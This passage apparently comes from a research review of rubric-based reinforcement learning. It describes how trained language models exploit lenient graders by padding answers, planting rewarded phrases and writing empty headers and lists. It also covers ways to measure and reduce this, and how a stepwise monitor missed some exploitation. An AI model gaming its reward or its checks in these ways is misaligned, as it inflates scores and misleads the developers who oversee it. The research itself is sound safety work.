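*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides some of the best evidence for the rival view. Adding the whole-answer criterion to the weighted sum, with no grouping, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as verbatim grouping did. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the criterion closely resembles what the physician criteria check. Still, filling a gap in the rubric recovered over a quarter of the loss, even though the formula remained a weighted sum. Adding the criterion to ProRubric gave 43.1, higher than either change alone, which suggests the two explanations describe partly different problems.

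Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report results in *Eat Your Precision* that at first seem to favor the formula. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical prompts and had GPT-5.4, without a rubric, compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The model trained with the ordinary weighted sum won 3.1 percent of the time. Adding two general criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, raised this only to 4.3 percent. Increasing the weight of absence-based criteria gave a win rate of 8.5 percent.

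Their own reward, FORK, gave 68.0 percent. It splits a response into sentences and computes precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. It then takes the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and rubric coverage $C$:

$$r=\frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

The harmonic mean of coverage and precision stays low when either is low, so a padded answer can't make up for its useless sentences by covering more criteria. With coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.1, an ordinary average gives 0.5 but the harmonic mean gives 0.18.

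The jump from 4.3 to 68.0 percent can't be attributed to the formula alone, though, because FORK also measures padding sentence by sentence and gives it much more influence on the reward. Two extra criteria of average weight in a rubric of 26 would control only about 7 percent of the reward. The whole-answer criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* controlled between a sixth and a third, which may be why it worked much better.

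Ryu and colleagues also tried an ordinary average of precision and coverage. Compared with the harmonic mean, it raised precision slightly, from 53.2 to 55.3 percent, but lowered coverage from 32.5 to 26.2 percent. So an additive formula can stop padding if it gives precision enough weight. But the policy then compensated in the other direction, giving up coverage to gain precision.

These results suggest that both the weighted sum and the missing criteria contribute to the problem. A weighted sum can penalize padding only if the rubric has a criterion against it, and that criterion must carry enough weight to offset many small gains. The evidence against the weighted sum is stronger for planted names, because verbatim grouping removed the reward for them in medicine without adding any criterion.

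### Credit that depends on another criterion

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group as equally necessary. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, instead use a graph that records which criteria depend on which. They use "false credit propagation" to mean that a criterion adds a reward or penalty when the condition that would justify it is absent. In one of their medical examples, one criterion requires the response to explain that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal, and another requires it to conclude that low potassium is probably not the main cause. A weighted sum gives full credit for the conclusion even if the response leaves out the explanation.

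A language model builds the graph once for each rubric, before training. Every link has a retention factor $\lambda$, which is the share of a criterion's score that survives when the criterion it depends on fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the second criterion only applies if the first holds. The method, called GEAR, then adjusts the grader's score $p_i$ for criterion $i$:

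$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \text{Pa}(i)}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

where $\text{Pa}(i)$ contains the criteria that $i$ depends on. In the potassium example, which is a strong prerequisite, a response that states the conclusion but fails the explanation keeps 20 percent of the credit for the conclusion. If the grader gives the explanation a score of 0.5, the conclusion keeps 60 percent. The final reward is still a weighted sum, but of the adjusted scores.

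Across benchmarks for medicine, writing and law, GEAR raised the average score from 66.4 to 72.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.6 to 73.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. A graph with randomly rewired links did slightly worse than the weighted sum, so the improvement didn't come from withholding credit alone. These scores measure how well responses satisfy the benchmarks' own rubrics, which is closer to coverage than to appropriateness, and they don't show whether GEAR would prevent the loss in the medical experiments above. But people preferred GEAR's responses in 72.9 percent of the blind comparisons where they had a preference.

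Lv and colleagues also report that GEAR cut the credit and penalties applied despite failed conditions by 96.5 percent. That figure is partly built in, because the measurement uses the same graph and scores as the reward. On 300 human-labeled cases, the reduction was about 88 percent. GEAR can't help when the grader accepts a bare mention of the prerequisite, because the response can then earn the rest of the credit.

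Rewording each dependent criterion to state what it depends on, while keeping the ordinary weighted sum, achieved about half of GEAR's improvement. This is further evidence that wording and aggregation both matter.

One result is hard to reconcile with conjunctive grouping. When a failed prerequisite removed all the credit that depended on it, average scores fell to 64.0 and 64.1, below the weighted sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that such a strict rule throws away valid partial credit when the grader makes mistakes. Verbatim grouping looks just as strict, yet it raised both coverage and appropriateness. The grading procedure may explain the difference, because a grader that gives one verdict on a whole group can overlook a trivial gap, whereas strict gating applies every separate error mechanically. The small size of the grader that Lv and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B, may also contribute.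 Neither paper tested these explanations.

A strict rule may be easier to defend if it covers only a few criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and labels each criterion essential or additional. The reward drops to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The full method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, but it changes much more than how the criteria are combined. Fan and Yoon's grader applies a similar weakest-link rule within a single criterion.

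For the patient in the car accident, the answer that omits only the urgent care recommendation scores 0.96 under the weighted sum and 0.75 under grouping. If that recommendation were essential, the answer would score zero, and no amount of correct detail could make up for the omission. But the reward would then depend heavily on one verdict. If the grader accepted "seek care if you are concerned" as a recommendation of urgent care, the answer would receive all its other points.

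## How training turns an occasional mention into a habit

When a grader credits an empty phrase, it mis-scores one answer, but over hundreds of GRPO updates, a phrase that first appeared by chance can end up in nearly every answer.

### One extra credit in a group of sixteen

Suppose a policy writes 16 responses to the car-accident patient. Fifteen of them score 0.40. The other is identical except for the sentence "Whiplash is common after a collision", which adds 7 of 233 points, or 0.03. The group's average hardly changes, but the standard deviation is so small that dividing by it gives that response an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. A credit ten times as large would produce the same advantages, because the size of the credit cancels out when it is the only difference in the group.

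Scores in real groups vary more. If their standard deviation is 0.10, the whiplash sentence raises a response's advantage by only about 0.3. That makes the response more likely to beat the group average but seldom determines whether it does. Small credits have more influence when responses become alike, and many criteria don't separate responses at all. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, between 52.3 and 80.5 percent of criteria had the same verdict for every response in a group, depending on the policy and the dataset. In a rubric of 30 criteria, that would leave roughly 6 to 14 to determine which responses training favors.

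As the sentence spreads, its effect on the update changes. If 8 of the 16 otherwise equal responses contain it, those 8 get +1 and the rest get −1. If 15 contain it, they get only +0.26 each, but the one without it gets −3.87. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that once every response contains the sentence, it no longer affects the update, however high the scores are. The reward then stops strengthening the habit, but any response that omits the sentence still scores below the rest of its group.

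The whiplash sentence deserves its credit, but with a lenient grader the same process can also remove real content. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the credited criterion required, leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0 percent of the awards it had given the intact responses, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the two graders gave 93.1 and 95.0 percent of their original awards, respectively.

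For most of these criteria, then, a response with only the generic text would earn the same credit as one that also had the required content, so GRPO would not favor the second. Some of the edited responses may still have met the criterion, which would make the true rates of undeserved credit lower.

### Phrases that pay on many prompts

A habit spreads more easily when the same behavior earns credit on many prompts. The whiplash sentence is no use in an answer about a skin rash, but *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that generic criteria such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized" recur throughout rubric datasets. In its example, a policy learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" whatever the content. Every prompt with that criterion then reinforces the same opening. A policy that can't see the rubric, as in *Rubric-Grounded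 RL* (2026), gains by using the summary everywhere.

Some criteria reward exact words. Yang and colleagues print the 16 RubricHub criteria for a question about the usual age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires each of two names for the condition to appear at least twice, and a third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Using the phrase "ligament laxity" won't help with many other questions, but repeating terms and adding titled sections might.

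The rubric also has three criteria about the age after which the injury becomes rare, so one short section can earn credit three times.

### A bonus for certain words

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added a reward for a phrase to see how fast it would spread. Its training environment, CHERRL, uses two graders. The first scores a response against the rubric from 0 to 1. The second adds 0.5 if the response contains a planted feature, such as particular words. This let the researchers track the rubric score and the bonus separately while they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO.

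The prompts came from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, a collection of instructions with requirements that a grader can verify. Training rewarded "empower" and related forms on VerInstruct, and closing lines with the phrase "feel free" on HealthBench.

The researchers date the start of exploitation to the step when the bonus makes up a noticeable part of the average reward and the planted feature is common among high-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. For the word bonus, this was step 91 on HealthBench and step 116 on VerInstruct. On HealthBench the phrase then spread quickly, passing 20 percent of high-scoring responses at step 93, 40 percent at step 103 and 60 percent at step 111.

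Those percentages probably overstate how common the phrase was among all responses. A response counted as high-scoring if its total was at least 0.99, and a response that earned the bonus needed only 0.49 from the ordinary grader.

The researchers then tested the policies on benchmarks without the bonus. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Reward during training | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct | HealthBench, after training on HealthBench |
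|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary rubric score | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Rubric score plus bonus for words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Rubric score plus bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

After training with the word bonus, the policy followed instructions worse than before. On HealthBench, it improved about a third as much as with ordinary training.

However, the bonus was artificial, and the words were not rubric keywords, since no criterion required "empower". The bonus was available on every prompt and was worth as much as 15 criteria in a rubric of 30 equally weighted ones. The experiment shows how GRPO makes wording more common when it is reliably rewarded, but it doesn't show that ordinary rubrics reward any wording so heavily.

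Reducing the bonus to 0.3 delayed the start on HealthBench from step 91 to step 133, and raising the bonus to 1.0 moved the start up to step 70. With each of the three bonuses, the phrase took 18 to 29 steps to go from 20 to 60 percent of high-scoring responses. Even the smallest bonus was worth nine criteria, so the experiment doesn't show how long a mention worth one criterion would take to spread.

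Rewarded words also spread faster in training than behavior that is harder to produce. When the researchers told the untrained model to use the rewarded words, it did so in all 300 trials, but it produced a required three-part format in only 66 percent of trials. In training, the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent. Naming a concept from a rubric is probably more like using a rewarded word than producing the format.

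A habit like this can be hard to notice in a single answer, because telling a patient to feel free to ask more questions is normal. A monitoring model that examined sampled training steps one at a time missed the exploitation in three of six runs, including the one with that phrase. An agent that could compare early and late responses detected it in all six.

### Which shortcuts training finds first

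The paper also tested bonuses for polite or reassuring closing phrases, self-praise and the three-part format. Six of the eight combinations of dataset and bonus led to exploitation. The table lists them with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation started. The ratio compares the odds that a successful response contains the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A response counts as successful if its ordinary score is above 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

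| Dataset | Bonus for | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the policy found shortcuts with higher odds ratios sooner. The researchers suggest that a feature often found in good answers gets reinforced along with them, which makes sense because a GRPO update applies to the whole response. If a phrase is more common in poor answers, the bonus has to overcome that initial disadvantage.

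The researchers' other runs fit this explanation less well. They repeated the format bonus on VerInstruct and the word bonus on HealthBench, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At 0.3, the format had a higher odds ratio than the words (0.88 against 0.79), but the model started exploiting it later, at step 316 rather than step 133. At 1.0, the odds ratios were 0.95 for the format and 0.87 for the words, and exploitation started at steps 262 and 70, respectively. The researchers state that the relationship holds for every size of bonus, but these two comparisons show the reverse. The tasks differ and the format is harder to write, so association with good answers can't be the only influence.

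How common a feature is at the start of training probably matters as well, because GRPO can't reinforce a feature that appears in none of the sampled responses. In the two runs without exploitation, the bonus was for closing phrases on VerInstruct and for the format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that both features were too rare for the policy to find in the time available.

If the association does matter, rubric terms are likely to be reinforced because good answers often contain them. A good answer about warfarin, for example, will usually name bleeding, diet and blood tests, so training can reinforce those words before the policy is rewarded for using the words alone.

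### Headers and placeholder lists

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without a planted bonus, using RubricHub's medical prompts, the usual weighted sum as the reward, and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they gave the model the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score its answers. They didn't use the stronger grader for the reward because it costs 20 times as much.

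At first both scores rose. The score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 percent. In a parallel run on science prompts, the stronger grader's score on ResearchQA fell further, from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent by step 600.

Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. On science prompts, every late response reached the length limit. This is some of the closest evidence that rubric training can produce the perfunctory sections and lists of criterion-stuffing. The paper describes these answers but doesn't print one or count how many contain each feature, so readers can't tell how often a header was empty. Answers that reached the limit may have been cut off, which could account for part of the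 lower score.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a related pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's chat prompts. The policy met more criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant content, while its scores on criteria about conciseness fell. Its average answer grew from 3,744 to 5,180 units of length between steps 400 and 600. (The paper doesn't specify whether these are characters or tokens.)

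### Scoring each step on part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent these habits with Rubric Dropout, which removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step but always leaves at least three. The grader still judges the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra grading.

At each training step, the method draws a new selection of criteria to leave out and applies it to every response to the same prompt. If one response were scored without the criterion about whiplash and another without the one about urgent care, their scores would measure different things and GRPO couldn't compare them. Benchmark scores always use the full rubric.

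The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column shows what the paper calls overclaim, the share of all criteria that the training grader credited and the stronger grader rejected. (The exploitation rate, by contrast, counts only newly credited criteria.)

| Training prompts | Criteria removed | Stronger grader's score | Best score at any checkpoint | Overclaim |
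|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 28.2 | 31.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 29.2 | 30.9 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 30.1 | 31.5 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 50.4 | 67.5 | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 56.8 | 69.4 | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 57.4 | 69.8 | 29.5% |

Removing about half the criteria, known as dropout, raised the stronger grader's score by 2.0 points in medicine, before rounding, and by 7.0 in science. Peak scores differ much less with and without dropout, so it mainly reduces the decline after the peak but doesn't prevent it. Even with dropout, the two graders disagreed about more than a third of the medical criteria. Removing 60 percent of the criteria was too much, and the medical score fell to 27.7.

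Dropout barely changed the policy's reward on its own training prompts. In medicine, the policy averaged 98.0 percent of the available points without dropout and 97.6 percent when dropout removed about half the criteria. A developer who looked only at this reward would have seen no reason to use dropout.

Dropout helped most on criteria that a bare mention does least to satisfy. At step 600, according to the stronger grader, the medical policy trained without dropout met 31.3 percent of the criteria about adapting to the user's context, while the one trained with half the criteria removed met 44.0 percent. The share of communication criteria met rose only from 35.4 to 35.9 percent. In science, the share rose from 41.9 to 55.9 percent for criteria that require a comparison, from 52.4 to 64.8 percent for those about limitations, and from 59.5 to 63.4 percent for those that call for examples.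 An answer can give an example just by naming it, but to compare two methods it has to describe how they differ.

Almost all these results come from single training runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical prompts with half the criteria removed, and it scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. Training without dropout had scored 23.2, so the second run showed no gain. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs is also larger than the 2.0-point medical gain for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 7.0-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

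Xia and colleagues independently tested both dropout rates on Qwen3-4B with a different grader, GPT-4.1 mini, and measured performance late in training on four benchmarks for chat, science and medicine. All eight comparisons favored dropout, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. This consistency makes a real benefit more likely, but the scores don't measure whether the answers contained fewer hollow mentions.

### Why random removal might help

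Yang and colleagues borrow the idea from dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training so that it can't depend on any one of them. A shortcut aimed at one criterion earns no reward when the selection leaves that criterion out.

They also give a short derivation. Let $u_i$ be response $i$'s lead over the group average in rubric points, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If each criterion has an independent chance $f$ of removal, then

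$$\mathbb{E}[u_i]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_{k,i},\qquad \text{Var}[u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_{k,i}$ is the response's verdict on it minus the group's average verdict. On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same factor, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels a common factor. What remains is noise.

The noise affects some responses more than others. Suppose two responses each lead their peers by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. With half the criteria removed, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first loses its whole lead in half of the steps and the second in only one step out of 16. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow narrow shortcuts more than broad improvements.

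The paper offers this account as "motivating intuition only". The account is also hard to apply to the shortcuts the paper is most concerned about. Each prompt gets its own random selection, so a template that earns reward on 100 prompts in a step would still earn it on about 50 of them. Across that many prompts, much of the noise should average out. Answers late in training were more varied with dropout, which is consistent with the policy relying less on templates but doesn't show why it would.

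Ordinary dropout often leaves part of a repeated criterion in place. If three criteria reward the same short section, as in the rubric for nursemaid's elbow, giving each an independent 50% chance of removal takes away all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar text and removes each group as a unit, so that all three disappear half the time. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Block Dropout improved on ordinary dropout by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science, and reduced overclaim by a further 2.7 and 1.7 points. The largest reported gain over ordinary dropout was 2.8 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, but in the earlier pair of runs Block Dropout did 1.1 points worse.

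### Giving more weight to criteria that vary

A developer could instead put more of the reward on criteria that distinguish between responses. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, argue for this because many important criteria are already met by every response or by none. Their method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts differ between responses in a group. It beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same performance in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps.

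When Yang and colleagues tried POW3R on their medical prompts, it did worse than ordinary training. The stronger grader's score averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, and overclaim rose from 40.4 to 42.2 percent. POW3R's best score, 31.0, was almost the same as ordinary training's, so the lower average again came from the decline after the peak.

Yang and colleagues suggest that reweighting may concentrate pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. The arithmetic supports this, because POW3R gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary more, and yes/no verdicts vary most when half the responses pass. If a lenient grader credits a new phrase, the criterion therefore gets its greatest weight when about half the responses use it and the phrase is still spreading.

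Nobody has tested that explanation, and the comparison has weaknesses. The 1.2-point difference comes from one run of each kind. Yang and colleagues also left out two parts of the original method, balancing weights within categories of criteria and smoothing them over time.

A different grader may change the outcome. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* used GPT-5.5 as the grader, and POW3R averaged 74.7 percent of the available points across four datasets, compared with 73.8 percent for ordinary GRPO. If the grader is accurate, a criterion that varies within a group usually reflects a real difference between the responses, so raising its weight should do less harm. But these are rubric scores, with no separate measure of undeserved credit.

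Xia and colleagues tried another way of rebalancing a rubric, sorting the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, and giving each dimension equal weight. Averaging the five scores lowered performance late in training on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 67.4 to 64.8. The researchers attribute the drop to dimensions with few criteria, whose scores swing widely and dominate the average. When they put each dimension's scores on a common scale within the group before averaging, performance rose to 72.5, and the answers at step 600 were 13 percent shorter than with the ordinary reward.

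## How much of the credit gained in training is undeserved

When a policy's reward rises during training, some of the new points come from better answers and some from grading errors that the policy has learned to trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training grader has just begun to credit, and measure how many of them a stronger panel rejects. Overclaim, the measure Yang and colleagues used to test Rubric Dropout, doesn't isolate the new points because it also counts errors the grader was already making before training.

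### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answers the same 300 test prompts, and both the training grader and the reference panel grade its answers. The exploitation rate at checkpoint $t$ is

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,n_c\,r_c}{\sum_c w_c\,n_c}$$

where the sums run over every criterion of every prompt and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. The value of $n_c$ is 1 if the training grader marks the criterion met now but marked it unmet at the previous checkpoint. The value of $r_c$ is 1 if all three panel members mark it unmet now. Otherwise each is 0. A rate of 0 means that at least one panel member accepts every new credit, and a rate of 1 means that the whole panel rejects all of them.

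In this invented example, the policy answers the warfarin patient at two successive checkpoints. The training grader marks all four criteria as met for the second answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Grader's earlier verdict | Panel members who mark it met | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends regular blood tests | 5 | met | 3 of 3 | not new |
| Lists three signs of bleeding | 6 | unmet | 3 of 3 | new, correct |
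| Advises against ibuprofen and explains the bleeding risk | 4 | unmet | 0 of 3 | new, incorrect |
| States that leafy greens can weaken the drug's effect | 3 | unmet | 1 of 3 | new, not incorrect |

The new credit is worth 13 points, and the whole panel rejects 4 of them, so the rate of undeserved credit is 4/13, or 31 percent. If two rejections were enough, the 3 points for the leafy greens criterion would also count as undeserved, and the rate would be 7/13, or 54 percent.

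### Results with a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader. The other training settings were identical. The panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its verdicts never counted toward the reward.

| Field | Training grader | Exploitation rate during training |
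|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the whole panel rejected nearly two thirds of the newly credited weight. The policy's score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising almost to the end.

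HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, shows a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak grader went from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200 and fell back to 27.7. With the strong grader it reached 31.9 at step 350 and still scored 31.6 at step 450. (The paper's text puts the weak run's loss at 25 percent of its earlier gain, but the scores it lists imply about 19 percent.)

Larger models had the same problem. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the share of new credit that was wrong again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. The larger models did earn higher scores from the panel, so they learned more of what the rubrics required.

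The strong grader's exploitation rates are close to its ordinary error rate. The earlier rough estimate, based on its false positives, is that about 15 percent of its awards to an untrained policy's answers would be wrong in medicine and 17 percent in science. Training against it seems to have added few errors. For GPT-4o-mini, the same estimates are 31 and 44 percent, and its exploitation rates ended well above them.

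Some of the rise with the weak grader may come from measuring wrong credit as a share of all new credit. The policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so a criterion can switch from unmet to met by chance. Suppose chance and leniency together produce 40 points of wrong new credit at every checkpoint, while correct new credit falls from 60 points to 20 because the policy has stopped improving. The rate then rises from 40 to 67 percent with no increase in wrong credit per checkpoint. This can't be the whole explanation, because the weak grader's score continued to rise after the panel's peaked, so wrong credit must have accumulated. But the rise from 39 to 65 percent doesn't mean the policy was exploiting the grader 1.7 times as often.

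Each of these results also comes from a single training run.

### What the rate counts and misses

Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a wrong credit goes uncounted if even one panel member is lenient, as happened with the leafy greens. The strong grader's rate is less certain to be a lower bound, because the panel may reject some credits that a human expert would accept.

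The panel can also miss undeserved credit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes a case in which policies trained against reasoning models also fooled the stronger judge meant to check them. Their answers reached an 89.6 percent win rate on a creative-writing test. If a trained model's answers fool some or all of the panel in this way, the true rate of undeserved credit is higher than the measured rate.

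The rate includes every kind of wrong credit, such as accepting two symptoms when the criterion requires three. In the error taxonomy, the two types closest to mentioning a criterion without meeting it made up roughly 38 percent of incorrect credits. If that share holds for the final medical rate of 65 percent, about a quarter of the new credit went to such mentions. With the strong grader, the figure would be 6 to 8 percent. These estimates are crude because the 38 percent is uncertain and comes from an unweighted count of cases.

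The rate leaves out hollow text that meets a criterion requiring only a mention, because the panel accepts the mention too. It also leaves out a criterion that stays credited while the answer gets worse. Suppose the policy explains at step 100 why ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, but at step 125 only writes "Avoid ibuprofen." If the grader marks the criterion met both times, the credit isn't new, so the lost explanation doesn't affect the rate. This could happen often with a lenient grader, since GPT-4o-mini kept most of its awards in Fan and Yoon's deletion test.

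### Credit that stays when the answer gets worse

The comparison of two graders in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes undeserved credit. Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training grader, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both judged about 8,000 physician-written criteria that the policy had not trained on. On 27.5 percent of these criteria, Doubao-lite passed the untrained model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training with the weighted sum, this share rose to 46.2, 44.3 and 44.1 percent in three separate runs.

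These are shares of all the criteria, so they aren't directly comparable to the exploitation rate. The 27.5 percent also includes disagreement from any difference in strictness between the two graders. The increase of 17 to 19 points is more informative, since a grader that was more lenient by a fixed amount would have disagreed equally often before and after training.

Both graders scored the trained answers lower than the untrained ones on these physician criteria. Doubao-lite's average score fell from 78.0 to 69.8, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the extra disagreement therefore seems to come from credit that Doubao-lite already gave the untrained answers and kept giving as the answers got worse.

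On HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which are closer to what training rewarded, scores from both graders rose, but by different amounts. The last column of the table is calculated from the two gains.

| Training reward | Gain according to Doubao-lite | Gain according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Share of the gain not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +17.7 | +5.5 | 69% |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | +14.8 | +3.8 | 74% |
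| Verbatim groups | +15.6 | +7.2 | 54% |
| ProRubric | +17.2 | +8.4 | 51% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro confirmed less than a third of the gain from the weighted sum and about half of the gain from grouped criteria. This fits the editing test, where grouping removed most or all of the reward for naming an item. Doubao-lite tends to favor longer answers, but length alone doesn't explain the unconfirmed gain, since halving the length limit didn't reduce the share of the gain that was unconfirmed.

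The unconfirmed share isn't an error rate, because a stricter grader may give fewer points even for a real improvement, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro can also be wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested how much of a rubric score depended on an answer's claims about its own correctness. They regraded answers that made such claims, using a prompt that gave no credit for the claims alone and required the grader to support every content criterion it marked as met with a quotation. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, before any further check of the quotations. Some of that drop may come from excessive strictness, since a stricter prompt can also lower the scores of good answers. Requiring a quotation also wouldn't necessarily catch an answer that only mentions a topic, because the grader can quote "Diet is an important consideration with warfarin" as easily as a real explanation.

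### Judges who don't see the rubric

With the strong grader, the panel accepted most of the new credit, but the medical answers still got worse in other respects. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when judging without it.

For the comparison without the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had each judge see every pair in both orders and rate the answers from 1 to 7.

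| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The ratings don't show how much of the added text lacked substance. An answer could get a low conciseness rating for a "Safety considerations" section that says nothing useful, or for three paragraphs of accurate detail that nobody requested. The completeness scale depends on how many relevant topics the answer covers, so a judge might raise the rating for topics the answer only names.

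Other evidence suggests that much of the added text had content. Answers to a given prompt that satisfied more presence-based criteria also tended to contain more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44), while the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed. A policy that only added names and headings probably wouldn't produce so many extra claims. The stable error rate also helps explain the lower correctness rating, because the judges' scale counts errors, and an answer with twice as many claims at the same error rate contains twice as many errors.

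Ryu and colleagues used the same five dimensions to compare their reward, which penalizes unnecessary and incorrect sentences, with rewards based only on rubric coverage. The policy trained with their reward scored 2.64 points higher on conciseness, 1.30 higher on relevance, and almost the same on completeness (+0.05). If the coverage rewards had mostly added useful material, removing it should have lowered completeness. This suggests that much of the extra text was unnecessary, whether hollow, repetitive or off the subject.

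Preferences without a rubric also depend on the judge and the field. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the weighted sum in 65.7 percent of decided medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6 percent. In science the figures were 1.2 and 90.3 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently preferred the longer science answers for their completeness, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. In writing, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time. A developer can therefore treat a preference for the untrained model as a sign that something is wrong, but not as a measure of hollow credit.

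### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three strong graders at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check that uses no grader, the self-internalization gap. It measures how far the policy's ordinary answers are from those it would give if it could read the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds each of these answers with the rubric in view and without it. For an answer $o$, let $\ell^{\text{cond}}(o)$ be the average log-probability per token with the rubric, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)$ the average with only the user's prompt. The gap is

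$$\Delta^{(t)}=\text{mean}_o\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\right]$$

The gap is the answers' average log-probability without the rubric minus their average with it. It is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view and is less likely to produce them without it. Suppose the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, a gap of −0.3. If training raises the second figure to −0.9, the gap shrinks to −0.1, and the policy has become more likely to write such answers without the rubric.

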